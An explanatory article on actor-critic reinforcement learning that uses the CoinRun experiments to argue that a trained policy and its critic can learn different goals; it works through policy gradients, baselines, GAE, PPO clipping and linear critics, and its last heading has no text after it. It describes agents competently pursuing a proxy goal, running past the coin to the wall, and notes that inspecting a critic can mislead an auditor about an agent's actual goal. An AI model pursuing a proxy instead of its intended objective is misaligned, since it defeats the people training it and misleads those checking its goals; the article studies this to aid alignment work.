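# When an actor-critic agent's value estimates and its policy's goal diverge

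## Actors, critics and the goals agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An actor-critic agent has two trained outputs. The policy, or actor, turns what the agent observes into probabilities over actions. The critic uses the same observation to predict the reward still to come, as a single number.

An actor-critic agent's policy and critic can favor different outcomes, even though both learn from the same reward in the same episodes, often inside one neural network. The policy sometimes learns to pursue a feature that merely accompanied the reward during training, and the critic does not necessarily assign high value to that feature.

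Much of the evidence comes from video games, especially CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates new levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it for their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sees the pixels of the screen, starts at the left, and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one play-through of a level), and nothing else gives any reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

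### The basic quantities

At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, uses "state" for a complete description of the world and "observation" for what the agent sees of it, but follows the common practice of writing $s$ for both.

- The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
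- The reward, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, is the number the environment pays out for one step.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay.
- The return, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode.
- The on-policy value, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, is the average return from state $s$ when the agent acts by policy $\pi$ from there on.
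- The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$, is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ first, whether or not the policy favors it, and follows $\pi$ afterwards.
- The temporal-difference (TD) error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, is the amount by which one step of experience came out better or worse than the critic's prediction.

In the last formula, $V$ has no superscript because it stands for the critic's estimate of $V^\pi$, and that estimate can be wrong.

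Some numbers from CoinRun help. Langosco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999. A coin that the agent will reach 100 steps from now then adds $10 \times 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.05, to the return. *0. RL Basics*, a set of notes on a Stanford University site, gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor creates an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which here comes to 1,000. Now take a clumsier policy that dies on the way half the time. From the same state, with the same coin, its value is only about 4.5. A value always belongs to a state and a policy together. (Langosco and colleagues also rescaled rewards during training, so the raw outputs of their critic sit on a different scale from these figures.)

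### One pass through training

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, sets out a simple actor-critic algorithm as a loop. The policy and the critic begin with arbitrary parameters, and then the following repeats:

1. The policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in the current state, and the agent draws one and takes it.
2. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program records both.
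3. The program computes the target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, or just $r_t$ if the episode has ended, since no reward can follow. It subtracts the critic's present estimate to get the TD error and adjusts the critic's parameters so that $V(s_t)$ moves toward the target.
4. The program adjusts the policy's parameters with the same TD error. A positive error makes the action just taken more probable in that state, and a negative error makes it less probable.

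Suppose the agent stands one jump from the coin and the critic's estimate is 7. The agent jumps, collects 10, and the episode ends. The TD error is 10 + 0 − 7 = 3, so the estimate for that state rises and so does the probability of that jump. The next time the agent steps into that state, it earns no reward for the step, but the TD error for the step tends to be higher because the estimate for the state it leads to has risen. Over many episodes, credit spreads back from the coin toward the start of the level. Using the critic's own later estimates in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. The policy's update uses the TD error as a rough measure of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

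Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that works in batches. Their program played 256 steps in each of many parallel copies of the game, made three training passes over the results, then discarded the batch and started another. It played 200 million steps in total across 100,000 generated levels.

After training, the agent can run on the policy alone. The policy maps each observation to action probabilities, and the agent samples an action from them. In an agent of this type, the critic's estimate doesn't affect the choice, even if it is still computed. The critic influenced the policy only through training updates, so nothing corrects the policy if it departs from what the critic's estimates favor in an unfamiliar situation.

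### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues then tested their agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would hit it by chance. Their agents missed the coin less often than such a policy would, which suggests they were slightly sensitive to it even when every training coin had been at the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further.

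This is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves competently in new conditions but pursues something other than the true reward. The true reward is the signal used in training, here 10 for getting the coin, and is assumed to express what the designers want. A proxy is a feature or goal, such as moving right, that is correlated with the true reward in training but can stop being correlated with it later. Langosco and colleagues call the true reward the intended objective and the proxy the behavioral objective.

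The definition excludes two more familiar kinds of failure, incompetence and a badly written reward. An agent that froze or fell into the first pit on a rearranged level would also score badly, but its skills would have failed, and there would be no reason to think it had learned a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues worry more about competent failure, because an agent with its skills intact can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to show that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when the reward is correctly specified. The agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level.

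Training didn't correct the mistake because the training levels had no distinguishing states, meaning states where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true reward call for different actions or earn different returns. Every coin was against the wall, so running right also meant running to the coin, and the rewards provided no evidence against the proxy.

Training can also produce a policy that pursues the proxy when some training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. If the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training is at most $\varepsilon$, training could stop at a policy that pursues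 the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly by the true goal. This is because a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The theorem establishes only a possibility. It deliberately leaves out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and a training method to settle on one solution over another that fits the data about as well. Langosco and colleagues expect that bias to favor proxies that are simpler to compute or occur more often than the reward, and "move right" is one of the simplest goals possible in a platform game. The 2% result suggests that, at least in CoinRun, a small share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the reward is enough to change which goal the agent learns.

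### What it means for a policy to have a goal

Here, "the policy's goal is to move right" means that the agent's actions look like competent pursuit of that end across many levels, including unfamiliar ones. This is a description of behavior, and it doesn't require any part of the network to represent the goal explicitly.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a recorded trajectory $\tau$. Under the "agent" explanation, the trajectory comes from pursuing some reward function $R$, and its probability is a weighted average over candidate reward functions, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$, where $\eta(R)$ is the prior weight on $R$. Under the "device" explanation, the trajectory comes from some fixed rule linking inputs to actions, and its probability is a similar average over candidate rules. A policy counts as misgeneralizing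 its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation fits its trajectories better, on average, than the device explanation.

They tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that went efficiently to the goal's old position, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random unless it came upon a memorized route, the probability was about 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they rely on watching what the agent does.

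More recent work gives some reason to think such descriptions capture something stable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairings, and counted which object it reached first. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object on three quarters of the pairings. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time, although training had never required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. The scores are a goal in the sense meant here, but they exist only in the researchers' analysis.

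An agent's behavior can distinguish two possible goals only in situations where those goals lead to different actions. On ordinary test levels, "move right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same run, so Langosco and colleagues had to build a special level to separate them.

### The argument

The argument that the critic and the policy may part ways has three steps.

1. Training fits the critic directly to reward. Every target contains the reward that has just arrived, and any gap between estimate and target moves the estimate toward the target.
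2. Training fits the policy only to actions that earned reward. An update makes an action more or less probable in a state, and nothing in it requires the policy to represent what the reward was for.
3. So in situations unlike training the two may generalize differently, and the critic may go on tracking the true reward while the policy pursues a proxy.

The claim about the policy has fairly wide support. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a post that disputes some of the rhetoric on this subject, accepts that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. CoinRun is an example.

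The conclusion is less certain because it combines a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim, that the two outputs may generalize differently, is hard to deny, since they have different targets and nothing makes them agree outside the training data. The strong claim is that the critic will be the one that keeps tracking the true reward, and this doesn't follow. In training, being near the right-hand wall predicted the 10 points just as well as being near the coin, so a critic could fit the reward perfectly while relying on either. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent's policy and critic had learned two different proxies. The strong claim is therefore best treated as a possibility to test in each agent.

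This divergence matters because some people hope to learn an agent's goals from its critic. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests that a system's values may be much easier to interpret and edit directly through the critic than through the rest of the network. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post from January 2026, says model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent plans with a learned model of its world, has the advantage that a clear critic component determines the agent's goals. The hope is more reasonable for an agent that uses its critic to choose among plans, since errors in the critic then show up in the agent's behavior. The CoinRun agent does not use its critic this way.

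An auditor might pause a CoinRun agent on a level with the coin in the middle. If the critic had learned to respond to coins, its value estimate would rise as the agent approached the coin. The auditor might well conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin, but the policy would then take the agent past it to the wall.

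## How reward trains the critic and how it trains the policy

The critic and the policy learn from the same rewards by different rules. Training moves the critic's estimate toward a target value and makes the policy more likely to choose actions that turned out better than expected. How the policy's update rule uses the critic's output determines how much of what the critic has learned, including any proxy, can affect the policy.

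### The critic's rule: regression

For each state $s_t$ in a batch of experience, the training program computes a target $\hat V_t$. It then adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the average squared error:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t\big)^2$$

In the simple loop described earlier, the target is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which the program treats as a fixed number even though it contains the critic's estimate $V(s_{t+1})$. The target can also be the full return the agent went on to collect, or a blend of the two. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tried both the full return and a blend on simulated robots and noticed no difference in performance.

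Squared error is lowest when the estimate equals the average of the targets. Suppose the agent reaches the coin from some state in half its attempts and dies in the other half, so that the returns are 10 and 0 (ignoring discounting). An estimate $v$ then has an average squared error of $\tfrac12(v-10)^2 + \tfrac12 v^2$, which is 25 at the minimum, $v = 5$, and 34 at $v = 8$. Training would therefore lower the estimate of a critic that ranked every state correctly but valued this one at 8, because the error depends on the magnitudes of the estimates and not only on their order.

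The critic only has to predict returns accurately in states that the agent visits. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* that squared-error fitting leaves the critic's values unconstrained outside the training data. No CoinRun training level had a coin away from the wall, so the loss never included such a state. The critic's output there depends entirely on how the network generalizes.

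### The policy's rule: the policy gradient

Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected return, rather than making the policy match a target.

The derivation is shortest for a single decision with reward $R(a)$. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

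$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself. The program can therefore estimate it from experience, without a model of the environment and without knowing what the other actions would have earned. For a whole episode, the gradient sums one such term per step:

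$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The weight $\Psi_t$ can be the total reward of the episode, the reward that followed the action, the action value or the advantage. Schulman and colleagues list these among several choices with the same expected gradient and note that the advantage gives almost the least noise.

The policy has less to learn from reward than the critic, which is trained by regression to predict the size of returns. If one action leads to a return of 10 and the other to 9, the best policy always takes the first. The same is true if the returns are 10 and 0, or 1,010 and 1,000. The size of the gap affects how fast the policy learns and how much return it loses by choosing the wrong action, but a policy that ranks the actions correctly in the states it visits can't improve further.

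A result on reward shaping sharpens the contrast. Schulman and colleagues show that adding $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every reward, where $\Phi(s)$ is any function of the state, lowers the value of each state by $\Phi(s)$ but leaves every advantage unchanged. If $\Phi$ is the policy's own value function, a perfectly accurate critic for the reshaped rewards would output zero in every state, and the policy would still receive the same expected gradient as before.

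### Why a baseline cancels

The simplest use of a critic is as a baseline, a number $b(s)$ that the program subtracts from the return before weighting the gradient. Its average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing all of them by the same amount achieves nothing on average.

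For example, take a state with two actions, each with probability 0.5, and rewards of 10 and 0. A policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. At these probabilities, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the first action's logit is 0.5 when the agent draws the first action and −0.5 when it draws the second. Multiplying by reward minus baseline gives the push on that logit:

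| Baseline | Push after the first action (reward 10) | Push after the second action (reward 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | −5 | 10 | 2.5 |

For any baseline $b$, the average is $0.25(10 - b) + 0.25\,b = 2.5$. The baseline of 5, which is the state's true value, removes all the noise in this example, and reducing noise is the usual reason for training a critic. The baseline of 20 is far too high and makes the better action less probable whenever the agent tries it, but the average is still 2.5.

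Suppose a critic serves only as a baseline and has learned to respond to the wall. Its estimate rises as the agent nears the wall, but the estimate is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so it cancels out of the expected update. The critic therefore can't pass its "goal" to the policy through that update.

The proof's one condition is that, given the state, the baseline must be independent of the action drawn. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) state this explicitly in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. A baseline of 10 after the first action and 0 after the second would make every weight zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Refitting the critic to a new batch before computing that batch's advantages can cause this by accident. Schulman and colleagues warn against it, because a critic that had memorized the batch would make every TD error zero. Choi and colleagues risk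 the same problem because they predict the baseline from a language model's internal activity while it writes a response. To avoid it, they draw two responses to each prompt and take each one's baseline from the other.

### Where the critic's errors get through

The cancellation applies to the critic's estimate for the current state. But bootstrapping also uses the critic's estimate for the next state, which depends on the action.

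Suppose there is no discounting, and the two actions now give no immediate reward but lead to states with true values of 10 and 0. If the critic estimates both values correctly, the one-step TD errors give an expected gradient of $0.25 \times (10 - 0) = 2.5$, as before. If its estimates are 6 and 8, the gradient is $0.25 \times (6 - 8) = -0.5$. The policy would then learn to prefer the worse action, and collecting more data with the same policy wouldn't fix this while the critic's estimates stayed wrong.

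The gradient here depends only on the difference between the two estimates. If the critic valued the states at 16 and 6, both estimates would be too high by 6, but the gradient would still be 2.5.

Errors like this tend to shrink during training, because the agent later collects the 10 or the 0 and regression moves the estimates toward them. But the correct values keep changing as the policy changes. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, describe the critic as tracking a moving target and argue that its lag can dominate early training and remain significant throughout.

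### Generalized advantage estimation

A program can reduce its dependence on the critic by waiting for more real rewards before it bootstraps. The $k$-step estimate of the advantage uses $k$ observed rewards and then the critic's estimate for the state reached:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

A small $k$ relies heavily on the critic, while a large $k$ brings in the luck of many later actions. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analyzed in their 2015 paper, averages over all $k$ with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to a discounted sum of TD errors:

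$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is the one-step TD error. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline and its errors cancel from the expected gradient. Values in between introduce bias if the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues accepted some bias to greatly reduce noise. On a simulated walking biped, they got their best results with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, while $\lambda = 0$ performed poorly.

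The critic's errors do more damage when the reward takes longer to arrive. If the critic with estimates of 6 and 8 repeats its errors in every state along the two paths until the reward of 10 or 0 arrives, $n$ steps after the choice, the expected gradient is $0.25 \times (12\lambda^n - 2)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this is 2.35 for a delay of one step, so the error does little damage. The gradient falls to about zero at 35 steps and reaches −0.48 at 100.

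Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The weight on each successive TD error therefore shrinks by a factor of about 0.949, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, or about 20 steps. Regrouping the GAE sum shows what this means for the critic:

$$\hat A_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l r_{t+l} + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l V(s_{t+l+1})$$

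The first term is a baseline and cancels. The second contains the real rewards, and the third contains the critic's later estimates. A coin 100 steps away adds about 9.05 to the return but only about 0.05 to the second term, so nearly all the credit for setting off toward that coin has to come from the third.

The weights in the third term add up to about 0.98 over a long stretch of play, by a formula in Su and colleagues' analysis. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives a bound on the average error of a GAE estimate, which at these settings is 1.98 times the critic's largest error. The present-state baseline accounts for 1 of that 1.98, and the later estimates for the rest. These are worst-case figures, since errors that are the same in every later state largely cancel too, but they show that the critic could shape the CoinRun policy.

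This doesn't mean that the policy got its proxy from the critic. The advantages depend on the critic only through its value estimates for states in the training data. A critic could fit the training rewards by responding to either the wall or the coin. If one critic of each kind gave the same estimates on the training levels, both would produce the same advantages and therefore the same policy update. Through the advantages, bootstrapping passes on errors the critic makes during training, but no information about how the critic would generalize to a level with the coin somewhere else.

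### What PPO adds

Collecting experience is expensive, so it is tempting to update the policy many times on one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy destructively. PPO limits how much each action's probability can profitably change. Let $\rho_t$ be the action's new probability divided by the probability it had when the agent took it. PPO maximizes the average of

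$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

Langosco and colleagues set the clipping range $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If an action had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, that sample stops raising the probability once it reaches 0.6. If the advantage is negative, the sample stops lowering the probability at 0.4. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors, so a sample can still correct a probability that has moved the wrong way. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average normalized score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, where a random policy scored 0.

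Clipping makes the baseline result less exact. On the first update after collecting a batch, every ratio is 1 and the clipped and plain gradients agree. After that, which samples clipping removes from the gradient depends on the sign of the estimated advantage, which the critic's estimate can change. Su and colleagues measured the resulting distortion in a small eight-step task. With 64 updates per batch, the distortion was about five times larger for a slowly trained critic than for a quickly trained one. With 16 updates per batch, the policy never moved far enough for clipping to take effect.

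### One critic for many environments

The baseline proof applies to the average update at a fixed policy. In a real training run, each update depends on the particular samples drawn and changes the policy that generates the next ones, so even an unbiased baseline can affect the course of training.

Liu and colleagues studied the common practice of training one policy and one critic on many versions of a task at once. In their smallest example, two environments share a state, and the critic receives the same input in both. The better action earns 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 in the easy environment and 0 in the hard one. Regression moves the critic's estimate toward the pooled average, which approaches 0.6 as the policy improves. The advantage then has the wrong sign for the worse action in the easy environment (+0.3) and for the better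 action in the hard one (−0.4). Liu and colleagues call the gap between an environment's own value and the pooled value "value mismatch", and show that GAE spreads it over neighboring steps without removing it.

The expected update is still correct because the baseline cancels. For one-decision problems in which the same action is best in every environment, Liu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to that action with either a pooled critic or a separate value for each environment. With separate values, every update after some point makes the best action more probable, whereas with a pooled critic, updates in the wrong direction become smaller but never stop.

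They then tested a remedy on Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They gave the critic the identity of the current training level and a separate output for each level, but didn't give the policy the level's identity. The average score on unseen levels rose by 40.8% across the suite, and from 5.76 to 6.80 in CoinRun. The critic's extra capacity is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, because making the pooled critic about five times larger didn't help on a separate walking task.

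A critic can therefore affect how well a policy learns even when it doesn't change the expected update. It is less clear whether it can also affect which goal the policy learns in this way, because the convergence proof assumes a single best action. In the original CoinRun levels, running right and going for the coin could earn the same reward, and the proof doesn't show which of these goals a policy would learn from noisier updates.

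### Does a PPO policy optimize its critic?

PPO's policy update raises the probability of sampled actions with positive estimated advantages, and those estimates combine observed rewards with the critic's predictions. Langosco and colleagues write that in actor-critic methods the policy "learns to optimize an approximate value function" supplied by the critic. This common description is accurate for some other algorithms, which adjust the policy directly to raise the critic's output, but it is misleading for PPO. The critic also changes throughout training, and because it helps train the policy, it influences which states the agent visits.

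The agent chooses its actions without using the critic, both during training and afterwards. In PPO, for example, the policy alone chooses every action in a batch, and the program uses the critic to compute the advantages only after the batch is complete.

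## Whether the critic learns the reward or its proxy

The claim that the critic will keep tracking the true reward assumes that a critic fitted to that reward learns to respond to whatever earned it. The training data from the original CoinRun levels doesn't guarantee this.

A critic could fit those levels by responding to either the coin or the wall. If two such critics gave the same estimates in every state the agent visited, their TD errors would match too, so more training on the same kind of level couldn't favor either. The reward is correct, but it is only a number and doesn't identify which object it was given for.

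More than one critic therefore fits the data perfectly. *DR3* (2021), a paper on value-based reinforcement learning, starts from the same fact about parameters. In a large enough network, many parameter settings bring the TD error on the training data to zero, and the training dynamics determine which one the network reaches.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a related result for whole agents. It considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge badly elsewhere. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in those situations, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The condition for two critics to be indistinguishable is stricter, because predictions based on the coin and on the wall must give the same returns, not just favor the same actions.

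### A linear critic

The smallest useful example is a critic with two inputs and two weights:

$$V = w_{\text{coin}}\,x_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{wall}}\,x_{\text{wall}}$$

Each $x$ is 0 when its feature is absent. In every rewarded training state, both features are present with value 1 and the target is 10, so any weights that add up to 10 fit perfectly, such as 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 14 and −4.

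Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the value of the weight's feature. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and both stop at 5. The critic therefore splits the value equally between the coin and the wall, and predicts 5 when either appears without the other.

Now suppose the wall feature has a value of 2, rather than 1, whenever the wall is present. Each update then changes the wall's weight twice as much as the coin's, and training stops when $w_{\text{coin}} + 2w_{\text{wall}} = 10$, with $w_{\text{coin}} = 2$ and $w_{\text{wall}} = 4$. The critic now predicts $4 \times 2 = 8$ from the wall alone and 2 from the coin alone.

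| Strength of wall feature | Coin weight | Wall weight | Prediction for coin alone | Prediction for wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

All three critics have zero training error. The split arises because gradient descent in linear regression never moves the weights in a direction absent from the data, so they end at the perfect fit closest to where they started. *Direction Matters* (2020) reviews this property.

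The result therefore also depends on what the critic has already learned. If the critic had learned to predict 10 from the wall before any coin appeared, adding the coin would produce no error, and the coin's weight would stay at zero. Psychologists call this effect in animals blocking. The linear critic is an old model of animal learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* explains that in this model, cues that appear together add up to one prediction, and learning happens only when that prediction is wrong.

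Policies seem to split credit in a similar way. Brown and Young modeled each of their maze agents with just ten numbers, though the actual networks had 4.8 million parameters. In their model, training moves these numbers the shortest distance needed to bring the trained object's score up to a fixed level, with each color or shape scaled by its salience. With saliences of 1 and 2, a starting point of zero and a level of 10, the formula gives 2 and 4 again. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives they tried. They also found something like blocking. When an agent's second training goal shared a feature with its first, the agent came to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. They only studied behavior, though, and didn't examine the critics.

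### What makes a feature strong

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial classification tasks with two features and varied each property independently. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. Networks also relied too heavily on a feature that was right only 85% of the time when its advantage in availability was large enough.

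In one test, Hermann and colleagues used images of a circle and a square, and the color of each shape helped predict the correct answer. A standard image network relied too much on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape was the less reliable predictor. The same bias would favor CoinRun's tall wall over its small coin, although the study tested classifiers, not critics.

Simplicity also seems to matter. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on tasks where several cues worked equally well and found that they favored cues in a consistent order, with color ahead of orientation, for example. It suggests that this happens because simple cues correspond to far more of the possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to reach one of them. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, makes the same conjecture about the goals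 of reinforcement learning agents, without experiments. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The linear critic fits the commenter's view better, since it comes to rely on the stronger feature by learning it faster, and neither feature is simpler than the other.

We still can't reliably predict which feature a network will rely on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. The evidence from reinforcement learning is also mixed, even between two studies that both trained convolutional networks with PPO. Brown and Young's agents generalized more by shape than by color, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

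### Features that come early

Timing can matter even more than strength, because a critic has to predict reward before it arrives. Suppose the wall comes into view one step before the coin and stays in view. The critic must value two states, one with only the wall visible and one with both the wall and the coin visible. Ignoring discounting, both states have a value of 10, since the agent always collects the coin. The first state requires $w_{\text{wall}} = 10$, and the second requires $w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{wall}} = 10$, so the coin's weight must be zero.

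Here the data settle the question in favor of the proxy, and the critic that relies on the wall is the accurate one. If the coin came into view first, it would get all the weight instead. *The serial blocking effect* (Mahmud, Petrov and colleagues, 2019) describes a rodent experiment designed to test TD models of learning, and lists as one of the models' basic tenets that value moves back to the earliest reliable predictor of reward. In CoinRun, signs of progress through the level appear long before the agent touches anything, and they were good predictors in training.

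A real critic may also rely on something messier than either feature. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that TD learning pushes networks early in training to fit abrupt differences in value between states, which discourages generalization between them. On tasks with frequent rewards, their TD-trained networks generalized less between states than either networks trained with policy gradients or untrained networks. Such a critic's response to an unfamiliar level might not fit a simple description like "values the coin" or "values the wall".

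### Rare counterexamples

In principle, a few levels that separate the coin from the wall would remove the ambiguity. Suppose the earlier linear critic, with equally strong features, trains on data in which 1% of examples show only the coin, with a target of 10, another 1% show only the wall, with a target of 0, and the remaining 98% show both. The target of 10 for the coin alone assumes that the agent goes on to collect it. The only weights that fit every example are then 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall.

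How fast training gets there depends on the average products of the features:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each feature is present in 99% of examples, and both are present in 98%. This matrix scales the direction $(1, 1)$, in which both weights rise together, by 1.97, and the direction $(1, -1)$, in which the coin's weight rises and the wall's falls, by 0.01. These factors are the matrix's eigenvalues. Each training step removes a share of the remaining error in each direction proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so the critic learns to separate the coin from the wall 197 times more slowly than it learns that the two together are worth 10.

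With a step size of 0.1, the sum of the weights comes within 1% of its final value after 21 steps. At that point the weights are about 5.05 and 4.85. The average squared error has fallen from 99 to about 0.5, which would look like success on the training curve, but the critic still values the wall almost as much as the coin. The difference between the weights takes about 4,600 steps to come within 1% of its final value.

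More generally, if a share $p$ of examples shows only the coin and an equal share shows only the wall, the ratio between the two speeds is $(2-3p)/p$. It is 17 when $p$ is 10% and nearly 2,000 when $p$ is 0.1%. A stronger proxy widens the gap. When $p$ is 1%, doubling the strength of the wall feature raises the ratio from 197 to about 309.

*Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a linear critic that bootstraps with TD also learns each direction at a speed set by an eigenvalue, but of a different matrix, which accounts for how the features change from one state to the next. In a simple navigation task, its theory predicts slower learning when rewards are sparse than when they are dense. Rewards in CoinRun are sparse, with only one per level.

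Classifiers can take much longer to drop a misleading feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied linear classifiers on tasks where one feature always predicted the label and another usually did. Under the exponential loss they analyzed, the influence of the unreliable feature relative to the reliable one shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving it can mean squaring the training time. They also trained neural networks on two datasets that contained the same distinct images, but in one they repeated the images that fit the misleading pattern until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Networks trained on that dataset relied more on the misleading feature.

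The usual explanation is that a classifier's loss provides little correction once its answers are right. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a related effect, in which a feature learned quickly removes the error signal the network would need to learn other features. A critic trained on squared error is less prone to this problem when counterexamples exist. If the critic is linear, its error shrinks by a constant fraction at each step, however small, so it reaches the right weights with enough training. Consistent with this, Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but that adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias toward the more available feature. The two-weight example may therefore make deep critics look more reliable than they are.

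### How the critic could get ahead of the policy

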